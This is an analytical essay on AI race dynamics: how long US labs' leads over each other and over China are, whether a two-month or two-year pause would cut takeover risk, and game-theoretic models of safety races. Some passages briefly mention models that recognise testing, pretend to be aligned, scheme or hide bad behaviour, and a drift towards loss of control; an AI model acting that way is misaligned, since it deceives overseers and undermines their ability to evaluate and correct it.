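The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, gives an example of a shorter delay. It supposes that takeoff at full speed would last 18 months and carry a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. The US government then caps the risk each company may run, using estimates from outside assessors with the same access as employees. In this example, the cap cuts the chance of takeover to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. The numbers are illustrative, and the project says it is highly uncertain about them.

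The example doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from extra time. It allows each of three companies an average risk of roughly 1 percent a month, which over 18 months would produce a 42 percent chance of takeover, close to the 40 percent in the example. If the cap stretched takeoff to 30 months, each company would have to stay below about 0.6 percent a month to keep the total the same. A cap on risk also rewards companies for things besides going slowly, such as withdrawing a misaligned model or choosing a safer design that needs more computing power.

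### Two months and two years in Gan's equations

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has built the AI Futures Project's example into a formal model. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, mainly studies how much faster companies develop AI when they race, but the model also includes equations for how safety research reduces danger over time. Research builds up a stock of safety knowledge, *S*. This grows by 0.086 a month if the developer spends 5 percent of its computing power on safety, and it reduces the hazard at every later stage:

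hazard = hazard without safety knowledge × e^(−*S*)

Here e is the constant 2.718. Each month of a pause removes about 8 percent of whatever hazard still lies ahead. For pauses of two months and two years, the share left is:

after 2 months: e^(−0.086 × 2) ≈ 0.84

after 24 months: e^(−0.086 × 24) ≈ 0.13

A two-month pause therefore leaves 84 percent of the hazard, and a two-year pause leaves 13 percent. To turn this into a chance of catastrophe, Gan adds up the hazard over the whole of takeoff:

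chance of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−total hazard)

At full speed the total hazard is 1.39, which gives the 75 percent in the AI Futures Project's example. A pause also adds some hazard, because the developer's existing models could cause a catastrophe during it. The table includes this added hazard for a pause at the start of takeoff.

| Length of pause | Share of later hazard left | Chance of catastrophe, including during the pause |
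|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 75% |
| 2 months | 84% | 69% |
| 6 months | 60% | 57% |
| 12 months | 36% | 40% |
| 24 months | 13% | 18% |

In these equations, a two-month pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by six percentage points and a two-year pause lowers it by 57. The equations support Aschenbrenner's view that two years would be far better than two months, but not his claim that two months leave no margin at all, because in them even a very short pause helps somewhat.

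However, the result depends on a rate of learning that nobody has measured. Gan chose 0.086 so that a 12-month pause would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent, the same cut as in the AI Futures Project's example. Gan acknowledges that the 12 months are Gan's own assumption. If the same cut required a longer or shorter pause, both the rate and the comparison would change.

| Pause needed to cut the risk from 75% to 40% | Growth in safety knowledge per month | Chance of catastrophe after a 2-month pause | Chance of catastrophe after a 24-month pause |
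|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.169 | 63% | 4% |
| 12 months | 0.086 | 69% | 18% |
| 24 months | 0.045 | 72% | 40% |

In all three cases, two months remove only a small part of the risk. The benefit of two years is much less certain, since the remaining risk could be 4 percent or 40 percent.

A developer could learn faster by moving computing power from capability research to safety research. In Gan's model, this would raise safety research's share of computing power from 5 to 55 percent but only about double the rate of learning, because each extra chip adds less than the one before. A two-month pause would then achieve as much as a pause of just over four months without the shift, and would leave a 62 percent chance of catastrophe.

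Existing models add little danger in these calculations, about 0.2 percent a month, because they are at their weakest when takeoff begins. Models halfway up Gan's capability scale would add about 5 percent a month at first, so a developer that paused there would face much of the danger while it waited. A two-year pause at that point would lower the overall chance of catastrophe only from 75 to 64 percent. Gan assumes, though, that safety research gets no faster as AI improves, whereas Greenblatt and Larsen expect faster safety research to be the main benefit of a late pause.

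It also assumes that safety knowledge builds up steadily. If alignment depended on a single discovery, the risk might hardly change for years and then fall sharply. A developer with a two-year lead might gain almost nothing from it, or might make the discovery in the first month.

### How much research AI can do

If AI could do most of the safety research, a short lead might be enough. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Growth that fast could soon transform research, but leading a quarter of the work doesn't make the whole of it much faster. Even if the 26 percent took no time at all, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast unless AI also sped up the rest:

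1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is consistent with this. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. By Greenblatt's rule of thumb, AI that doubled the speed of capability research would make safety research about one and a half times as fast, so safety work that takes three months without AI would take about two.

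AI has improved fastest at research tasks with clear instructions and checkable results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which AI has to reproduce a published paper's results by rerunning its code. AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024, and 15 months later they had almost no room left to improve. They are also getting better at deciding what to do next. In another experiment, Anthropic compared Claude's choices with those of human researchers at difficult points in real projects. Claude's choice held up against the human's 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent by April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

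Open-ended research is harder for AI. In tests by Kapoor and colleagues, AI agents wrote papers that expert reviewers rejected. The agents could do the engineering but struggled with other critical parts of research. A second model failed in the same ways.

Alignment researchers often can't measure whether a new method works, whereas capability researchers can measure whether one improves training. If an AI system produces a method meant to stop later models from scheming, people may have to study it for months before they can believe it works, and an overconfident write-up would make the method harder to evaluate.

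More capable models can do more of the safety research, but people may need more time to decide whether to trust it, partly because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Anthropic doesn't assume that the time saved will exceed the time added. The Decoder quotes the company as saying it would be good for the world to be able to slow or pause AI development so that alignment research can keep up. Anthropic is unsure whether anyone could solve alignment if AI systems came to improve themselves without human help, and it warns that rare faults could then become more common and less understood until people lost control.

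### What extra AI labour can't speed up

More AI researchers could quickly write monitoring software, search transcripts for bad behaviour and look for ways to make a model misbehave. These jobs are easy to divide among many workers, and people can often check the results.

Experiments need computers as well as researchers. If a training run takes three months, a million AI researchers can't finish it sooner without more chips, though they might need fewer runs if they chose their experiments better. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to set aside a share of their computing power for safety research, starting at around 5 percent and perhaps rising to 25 percent. This would let more experiments run at once, but a developer would still have to wait whenever one experiment depended on the result of another.

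Some decisions take time even when all the results are in. People have to judge whether a model is aligned or only pretending to be, and whether a method that works now will still work on a smarter system. AI can offer advice, but people then have to decide whether to trust that AI.

Outside reviewers also need time to run their own tests. AI could help them read documents and find weaknesses, but if they relied entirely on the developer's own models, their review would no longer be independent. Companies can avoid some of the delay by preparing early. The AI Futures Project recommends choosing and vetting auditors in advance, and agreeing on what they may see, so that they can start as soon as a government needs them.

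Suppose the remaining safety work would take 24 months without AI: 12 months of research labour, six months of experiments, and six months of human judgement and outside review. If each kind of work can start only when the previous one is finished, the total changes as follows.

| | Labour | Experiments | Judgement and review | Total in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help from AI | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
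| AI makes labour 10 times as fast | 1.2 | 6 | 6 | 13.2 |
| Experiments also run twice as fast | 1.2 | 3 | 6 | 10.2 |
| Checking also takes twice as long because AI is harder to monitor | 1.2 | 3 | 12 | 16.2 |

Making the labour ten times as fast saves almost 11 months, and any further speed-up would save little more. If AI then became harder to monitor, the extra checking could take more time than faster experiments save.

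The numbers are invented, but any lead is enough only if the remaining experiments, judgement and outside review take less time than the lead. Developers could shorten the remaining work by doing the slow parts early, such as studying how models hide bad behaviour and giving outside evaluators regular access. But they can't test the final system until it exists, and if those tests reveal a deep fault, retraining alone could take three months, which is longer than a two-month lead.

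## How large the leads are and what shortens them

No AI developer had a lead close to two years in late 2026, judging by public test scores. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were within about two months of one another, and most estimates put the best Chinese models three to ten months behind the best American ones. The estimates vary so much partly because researchers have to convert test scores into months.

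### How researchers turn scores into months

Researchers usually measure a follower's lag as the time since a leading developer first released a model that matched the follower's best score. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag behind closed models, which people can use only through the developer. He used an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time. On December 3 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

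The measured lag depends on which day the count stops. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and the lag grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. Moonshot's paying customers could use the model from October 23 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), when Moonshot was at most 52 days behind. The 52-day figure is the one that should worry a leader that fears being overtaken.

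Epoch AI repeated the comparison for every day from January to late May 2026 and found that open-weight models were four months behind on average. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. It counted an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model won in at least 5 percent of these recalculations, which is a generous rule. When Epoch required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months. This two-month difference between the rules is as long as Aschenbrenner's short lead.

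A quicker method is to divide by the leaders' recent pace:

lag in months ≈ gap in points / points the best score gains per month

The best score on Epoch's index rose from about 158 in early March 2026 to 174 in early November, or roughly two points a month. At that rate, a five-point gap equals about two and a half months of progress.

News reports often give the gap as a percentage, which can make it look smaller than it is. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence found Chinese models 6 percent behind American ones in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, gave a figure of about 3 percent in October. But on Epoch's index, open models trailed closed ones by eight points in early 2026, which was only about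 5 percent of the top score but amounted to a lag of four to six months.

All these methods measure how long ago the leader was where its rival is now. This equals the lead only if the rival covers the ground as fast as the leader did:

lead = lag × (leader's past speed / rival's future speed)

A rival that is three months behind and moves at half the leader's speed will need six months to reach where the leader is now. If it can copy much of what the leader did, it may need less than three.

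### Leads between companies

In October 2026 three American companies were almost level. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored 169 points, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). On November 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Anthropic had first reached 169 in September, so OpenAI was then at most about two months behind. This comparison leaves out the GPT-6.2 models that OpenAI has released since.

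Leads between companies are therefore close to Aschenbrenner's two months. GPT-4's year at the top of the index now looks like an exception.

Public scores can give a misleading picture of how far behind a company is, as Google's recent record shows. In early September its newest model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 157, a level OpenAI had reached in March, which suggests a lag of six months. About five weeks later, Gemini 4 Argon tied with a Claude model that was six weeks old. The apparent lag had shrunk by more than four months, and Google can't have caught up that much in five weeks. It was probably already building Argon in September, and Flash models are smaller and cheaper than a company's best models.

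### The American lead over China

The best Chinese models have mostly been open-weight, so the gap between open and closed models is also a rough estimate of the American lead over China. Raschka's three months and Epoch's four to six are both estimates of that gap. A Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models four months behind (Tom's Hardware, *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*). CAISI, the US government centre that tests AI models, found GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Zhipu about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025. GLM-5.2 was topping a coding ranking by June 2026, so its lag was around six months. By late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) was warning of a gap of up to nine months.

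Several groups have measured models' hacking ability separately, because attackers can do harm with it as soon as they get hold of it. In October, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch's cybersecurity index. Its score of 160 points was between those of GPT-5.4, released in March, and GPT-5.5, released in April. Barry puts its lag at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

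The UK's AI Security Institute measures the gap with its own tests. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models lagged the frontier on cyber tasks by four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On December 8, 2026, its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* reported that the gap had stayed about the same. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from October, did about as well as an Anthropic model from June on three simulated networks, though neither completed the institute's hardest one.

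| Kind of lead | Source and date | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic over OpenAI | Bogaart and colleagues, November 2026 | About 2 at most |
| Anthropic over Google, when Google released Gemini 4 Argon | Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | About 1.5 |
| Closed models over the best open-weight model, which is Chinese | Raschka, December 2026 | 3 |
| Closed models over the best American open-weight model | Raschka, December 2026 | 6 |
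| Closed over open-weight models, average | Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | 4 to 6 |
| Closed over open-weight models, cybersecurity | Barry, October 2026 | 6 to 7 |
| Closed over open-weight models, cybersecurity | AISI, July 2026 | 4 to 7 |

The national lead is therefore longer than two months but much shorter than two years, which is consistent with the six months that Kokotajlo and MIRI's treaty proposal both assume.

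### What distorts the figures

Developers can tune a model to well-known tests, so it scores better on them than on real work. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests. Open models were roughly four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. The same pattern appeared in July when CAISI (2026) and its British counterpart assessed Kimi K3's hacking ability. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that the model scored 32.2 percent, against an average of 76.2 percent for top American models. Moonshot's supporters had put it only about four months behind overall.

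A lead can appear to grow when the test changes. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro was three points behind the leader on Artificial Analysis's main index. An article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), reports that by December 8 the best Chinese model was 18 points behind. In between, Artificial Analysis had switched to a new version of the index that gives 60 percent of the weight to unpublished questions and 55 percent to complex agent tasks. The gap on the new version was already 12 points before the latest American releases, so much of the increase probably came from the harder test. The other six points look like a real loss of ground, because the best American score rose by seven points in just over a month and the best Chinese score by one.

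Two reasonable indexes can also disagree about how large a past lead was. By Raschka's count, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind the closed models in July 2024, which means it had matched a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-4o, released that May. The research firm SemiAnalysis concluded that no open model matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3 in December, seven months after GPT-4o's release. Estimates can differ even on a single test. In a discussion under *How far behind are open models*, DeepSeek V3 was either five months behind or eight to nine, depending on which score threshold counted as catching up.

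Unreleased models distort the figures in either direction. If both sides hold their models back for the same time, the lag stays the same. Otherwise:

true lag = public lag + leader's holding time − rival's holding time

If an American company keeps a model to itself for four months before releasing it and a Chinese rival does so for one, the real gap between them is three months longer than the gap between their public releases. Epoch thinks its estimate of the gap tends to be too low because leading closed companies don't always release their best models.

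Scores also don't measure how many copies of a model each side can run. 虎嗅网 cites an estimate that one leading American company has computing power equal to 1.8 million of Nvidia's B300 chips, more than 36 times as much as DeepSeek has. If AI did most of the research, a company with that advantage could run many more AI researchers and experiments than a rival with an equally good model. During takeoff, a three-month lead in scores could therefore become a much longer one.

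### What shortens a lead

Published research is the easiest thing to copy, and a rival can use it in its next training run. Sometimes just knowing that a method works helps. In September 2024 OpenAI showed with o1 that a model trained to reason at length could solve much harder problems, but it didn't publish the training method. DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, the following January, 130 days later by Raschka's count, and described how it trained the model. Other developers, including the leaders, could then use the method immediately. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap between open and closed models was smallest around that time.

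Training on a leading model's answers, called *distillation*, can begin as soon as the public can use that model. US security agencies have taken up American companies' complaints about it. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) writes in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that after American companies strengthened their defences, Chinese developers released no flagship model for about two months, which sceptics took as proof that they had depended on copying. Moonshot then released K3.1 Pro. Moonshot says the gains in its previous model came from its own changes to the model's design and training.

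This is some evidence that Chinese developers can make progress without distillation, but it doesn't show how much distillation helped. Moonshot could have collected data before the defences improved, and nobody outside the company knows what it trained on. 佘 makes the fair point that copying answers can help a developer catch up but not take the lead.

Theft could shorten a lead much faster. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which a 100-megabit-per-second connection could transfer in about 22 hours. The thief would still need enough chips to run it. Stolen methods take longer to use because the rival has to train its own model, perhaps for three months. It does avoid repeating the leader's failed experiments. Outsiders can't tell how often theft happens, since victims may not notice it or may keep quiet. The clearest public evidence concerns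 trade secrets. In 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres.

Employees who change jobs can legally take their knowledge of methods with them. In mid-2025 Meta, which had fallen behind, hired many researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other rivals at enormous expense. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark, which scored 155 on Epoch's index, about two months behind the leaders. Meta got close in less than a year, but it was also spending heavily on chips, and nobody can separate the effect of the hiring from that of the chips. Meta didn't stay close, and by December Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held all of the top ten places on Artificial Analysis's index.

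Following is also cheaper than leading. Epoch's data include a good example from 2025. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, and DeepSeek's updated R1 matched its score in May. Epoch estimates the computing power used to train them at:

Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations

DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025): 4.0 × 10²⁴ operations

DeepSeek needed about an eighth as much. At the threefold yearly rate Scher and colleagues cite, general improvements in algorithms would reduce the amount needed by a factor of only about 1.3 in three months. DeepSeek's own efficiency, what it learnt from others, and abilities that the index doesn't measure must account for the rest. Those unmeasured abilities may be important, since Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks closed models are generally more robust and useful than open ones with similar scores.

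Matching a leader's model keeps getting cheaper after the first rival catches up. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that models small enough to run on consumer hardware match the best performance from a year or less earlier. A leader that slows down to prevent misuse therefore has to consider many more people than just its nearest rival.

### What lengthens a lead

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since that year and about 10 percent to China. Export controls are only one cause of the gap. American companies also have far more money to spend.

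That advantage has not produced the growing lead that Kokotajlo's rough square-root rule predicts. Under the rule, a country with 7.2 times as much computing power would do AI research about 2.7 times as fast, and its rival would fall another seven or eight months behind every year. Epoch put the average lag for open-weight models at three months between January 2023 and October 2025, and four months in early 2026. According to 4o4-ai's summary of his predictions, Lambert was surprised that closed models had not pulled further ahead by mid-2026, given the difference in computing power. Either the rule overstates how much chips speed up research, or copying and efficient engineering have made up for nearly all of the shortage.

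Chips may matter more from now on, because agent tasks and AI-led research use a great deal of computing power after training, and copying a rival's methods doesn't provide it. The cost of running models already partly reflects this. On Artificial Analysis's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at about $1 per task, while Zhipu's GLM-5.4 scored 42 at about $5. New computing capacity is also doubling every nine months, so a country's share of the world's total would roughly halve in that time if it could add no chips. A change in export rules could therefore have a visible effect on the gap within a year, even though the first few years of controls did little to widen it.

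Secrecy can lengthen a lead by keeping a model's answers away from rivals, but one recent case suggests that the effect is small. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish without help, and gave only selected defenders access. They used the head start to find more than 10,000 weaknesses in important software. About five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reported that Zhipu's freely downloadable model had similar abilities. This lag was not longer than is usual in cybersecurity. However, rivals could also have used answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was nearly as good at hacking and went on sale in April too. Hiding a model can't lengthen a company's lead much if a competitor sells a similar one.

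Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed companies may also pull ahead by continuously training their models on users' feedback, which developers of freely downloaded models rarely see.

AI that speeds up the leader's own research could do more than any of these. The lead grows whenever the leader moves faster than its rival. If the leader's speed is *a* times the rival's for *t* months:

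new lead = old lead + (*a* − 1) × *t*

The table starts from a three-month lead and assumes that the rival can't copy anything extra as the leader pulls away.

| Leader's speed compared with its rival's | Lead after 12 months |
|---|---|
| The same | 3 months |
| 1.25 times | 6 months |
| 2 times | 15 months |
| 2.75 times | 24 months |

The leader would have to move 2.75 times as fast as its rival for a year to extend its lead from three months to two years. There are signs of acceleration. According to 虎嗅网, the average OpenAI researcher's AI agents now do 5.7 days' work each day, up from half a day. Claude Fable 5.2 also scored higher than Epoch's trend predicted, though Epoch warns that this is a single result. But Anthropic said in August that AI had not yet doubled its research speed. The leader's rivals also use AI for research, and any of them can download a model that is only about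 three months behind the best.

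## Why competition lowers safety: the basic model

The shorter a developer's lead, the more it risks by stopping for safety work. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) presents a short mathematical model of this idea, which many later researchers have extended. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each decides how much safety to give up for speed.

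### How the model works

Each team has a capability, *c*, which reflects its skill and resources. It chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is:

score = *c* − *s*

The team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works as intended with probability *s*, and otherwise it causes a disaster for every team. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is *enmity*, a measure of how bad it is to lose to a rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 considers losing as bad as a disaster.

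Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can, because a disaster would cost it the prize, but if it takes too many precautions its rival will overtake it. When the leader chooses safety *s*, the rival can win only by choosing a level just below *s* − Δ. The rival compares two values:

value of overtaking ≈ *s* − Δ

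value of letting the leader win = (1 − *e*) × *s*

Overtaking pays if *s* − Δ is greater than (1 − *e*) × *s*, which is the same as *s* being greater than Δ/*e*. The leader therefore goes no higher than that:

leader's safety = Δ / *e*, up to a maximum of 1

This matches the paper's result. Neither team can now do better by changing its own choice, a situation economists call a Nash equilibrium.

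| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

At maximum enmity, the rival takes no precautions, so the leader can take only as many as its lead allows. At an enmity of 0.5, the rival has something to lose from a disaster and takes some precautions too. A leader with a lead of 0.2 can then double its safety level, from 0.2 to 0.4. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) show in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* that the rival's safety level is 1 − *e* times the leader's, where *e* is enmity, so here it is 0.2.

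The lead in this model is an amount of capability, not a number of months. One unit is the capability a team gives up when it goes from no precautions to complete safety, so a lead of 0.2 covers a fifth of that cost. The model has no clock, but a rough conversion is possible. If complete safety would delay a team by *D* months, then:

lead needed for complete safety = *e* × *D*

At maximum enmity, the chance of disaster would be as follows.

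| Delay for complete safety | With a 2-month lead | With a 24-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 0% | 0% |
| 12 months | 83% | 0% |
| 48 months | 96% | 50% |

As in Aschenbrenner's argument, the value of a long lead depends on how long safety work takes. In the model, it also depends on enmity, meaning how much each side fears losing. Halving enmity makes the leader as safe as doubling its lead would.

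### More teams and more information

To calculate the average danger, Armstrong and colleagues assume that each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum. When the maximum is high, skill affects who wins much more than cutting corners does. They compare races in which nobody knows any team's capability, each team knows only its own, or everyone knows everything. The table gives the chance of disaster in some examples, calculated from their formulas.

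| Teams | Enmity | Maximum capability | Nobody knows | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

Adding teams usually makes a race more dangerous. If every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader neglects safety when the second team is close behind, which is usually the case when there are many teams. The exception is a race in which skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. In the last two rows, adding three teams lowers the risk from 3 percent to 1 percent.

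Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion about the number of competitors using a different model. In their model, when an industry with a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, it spends more of those resources on speed and less on safety. They also find that if the market is large enough, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off.

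*Racing to the Precipice* finds that information tends to make races more dangerous. Teams that know nothing about capabilities are always the safest, since none of them can tell whether cutting corners would win the race. Sharing information among all the teams usually adds more risk, because the leader can then see when a rival is close. But when skill matters little and enmity is low, as in the third row, a race is safer if every team knows all the teams' capabilities than if each knows only its own.

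This result depends on the most advanced team always winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to the model, so a team that is slightly ahead can still lose. Cutting corners then helps a team less, and races are usually safer. Sharing information also becomes safer than keeping it private, unless a small advantage is almost certain to decide the race. Teams cut fewer corners when they learn they are far apart, and this improves safety more than learning they are close reduces it.

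The missile race of the 1950s shows how bad information can make a country rush. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, partly because the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of turning them out "like sausages". The United States hurried to catch up. When it discovered its mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

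The model is therefore a weak argument for secrecy among AI companies. Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can prevent the trust that teams need to reach an agreement. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which models two firms over time, finds that hidden capabilities make it harder for both to hold back. The leading companies can already see roughly where they stand from public test scores, and Anthropic and OpenAI have been within about two months of each other. If a small advantage were enough to win, this situation would be close to the most dangerous case in the original model.

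### Why companies can't simply choose to be careful

Both teams can end up worse off than they need to be. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader can expect a value of 0.4 and its rival 0.2. If both took complete precautions, the leader would still win, and it would get 1 and its rival 0.5. But the rival could then do better by cutting its safety to just under 0.8 and winning, so neither team can rely on the other to stay careful.

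Askell and colleagues call this a *collective action problem*, in which everyone would gain if all cooperated, but each expects to gain more by not cooperating. Such problems aren't always bad for the public, since a price war hurts the companies in it but helps their customers. However, a race to cut safety can hurt both the companies and everyone else.

"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" identifies five things that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety. A company has more reason to be careful if it trusts its rivals to be careful too, and if it would gain a lot when everyone is. It also has more reason if it would lose little by being the only careful one, gain little by cutting corners while others are careful, and suffer badly if everyone cut corners. A close race makes cooperation harder, because a company that cuts corners is more likely to take first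 place, and its rivals know this.

Katzke and Futerman's made-up payoffs for the United States and China show how much one of these factors can matter. When a country that holds back alone gets nothing, each needs to be only 11 percent confident that the other will hold back. If a country that held back alone instead lost half as much as it would gain from both holding back, each would need to be 43 percent confident.

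Drug companies also want to be first, but they don't usually compete by abandoning safety tests. Askell and colleagues think this is because regulators, courts and customers punish companies for unsafe products enough to stop standards from falling too far. They expect these pressures to be weaker for AI. Customers can't judge how safe a complex model is, and its developer may not know either. Much of the harm could fall on people who never bought the product. A court can't make a company pay more than it has, so it may give too little thought to a catastrophe that would bankrupt it many times over. Companies can also move to countries with looser rules.

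Companies that deal with one another repeatedly have an incentive to keep their word, because a rival can retaliate if they break it. Very fast progress would weaken this incentive, since one company might get so far ahead that it no longer had to fear retaliation. Industries can also regulate themselves, with mixed success. Askell and colleagues contrast the US nuclear industry's inspection body with a similar programme for chemical companies. The nuclear body has generally worked better, perhaps because a government regulator monitors it and can impose real penalties.

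Another approach is to make losing the race less bad. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, extend the Armstrong model by having every company pledge, before the race, to give away a share of any enormous profits from AI. If the winner gives half to causes that all the companies value as much as their own profits, the effective enmity falls by half. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, this cuts the chance of disaster from 80 to 60 percent. Bova and colleagues find that companies would often gain by joining, especially when the race is most dangerous. The pledge could be written to take effect only once every company has signed, so that none has to commit first. But a company with transformative AI might be powerful enough to break its promise.

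### How the distance to the goal changes behaviour

Armstrong and colleagues treat the race as a single decision. Real companies also earn money along the way, and *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) finds that this can reverse the result. In its model, teams must complete a number of steps. They share some income at each step, and the first to finish wins a large prize. A team that skips precautions saves money and moves faster but risks a setback that wipes out its gains. Teams tend to copy whichever others are doing best.

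In the model's main example, the prize is worth 10,000 and the income is 4 per step. If the race lasts 100 steps, the prize is worth 100 per step, far more than the income. If it lasts a million steps, the prize is worth only 0.01 per step, and a steady income matters more than speed. When teams that always skip precautions had a 60 percent chance of a setback, they took over in short races and careful teams took over in long ones.

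For short races, Han and colleagues found two thresholds. Let *r* be the chance of a setback and *v* the speed of a reckless team compared with a careful one:

all teams are better off being careful if *r* > 1 − 1/*v*

teams learn to be careful if *r* > 1 − 1/(3*v*)

If skipping precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. When the risk is between them, the teams would all do better if they were all careful, but they learn to be reckless because a reckless team racing against a careful one takes the whole prize. This range widens with more teams, since it is more likely that at least one is reckless.

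Below 33 percent, Han and colleagues conclude that taking risks is better for everyone. Their model counts only the teams' gains and losses, so this conclusion may be reasonable for an ordinary product whose failure costs its maker money, but it would be a bad guide to a disaster that killed people outside the industry. They also tested setbacks that hurt every team in the race and found the same thresholds for short races, but that version still left out harm to the public.

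The finding about distance matters more for AI safety than the exact thresholds. A company that thinks superintelligence is decades away has good reason to protect its income and reputation, but these matter much less if it thinks superintelligence is a year away. The temptation to cut corners could therefore be strongest just before takeoff, when Greenblatt and Larsen want the leader to pause. It may depend as much on how close companies believe superintelligence is as on how close it really is.

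Han and some of the same colleagues later looked for a rule that regulators could use without knowing the risk in advance. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), teams may promise one another to be careful, and those that break the promise are slowed down as a penalty. Teams that make no promise may take risks without penalty, but if they refuse to join an agreement, rivals that would have been careful under it take risks too. In short races, these commitments increased safety where it was needed and interfered less with useful risk-taking than punishing every risky team did.

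### Where the assumptions may fail

The original model allows only one winner. If several companies can profit from advanced AI, losing is less painful, so enmity is lower and the leader can take more precautions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that people may overestimate the benefits of winning. But if the losers also build their AI, the winner's precautions don't protect everyone. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that risk rises as the loser's safety matters more, because each side's own precautions protect it less, so it takes fewer.

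In the original model, the leader is also safer the further ahead it is. Stafford and colleagues find that a larger lead doesn't always make the race as a whole safer. When a hostile rival is close enough to gamble on a risky technology, the danger falls if the rival catches up. A lead reduces the pressure on the leader but can increase it on a rival that still has a chance of winning.

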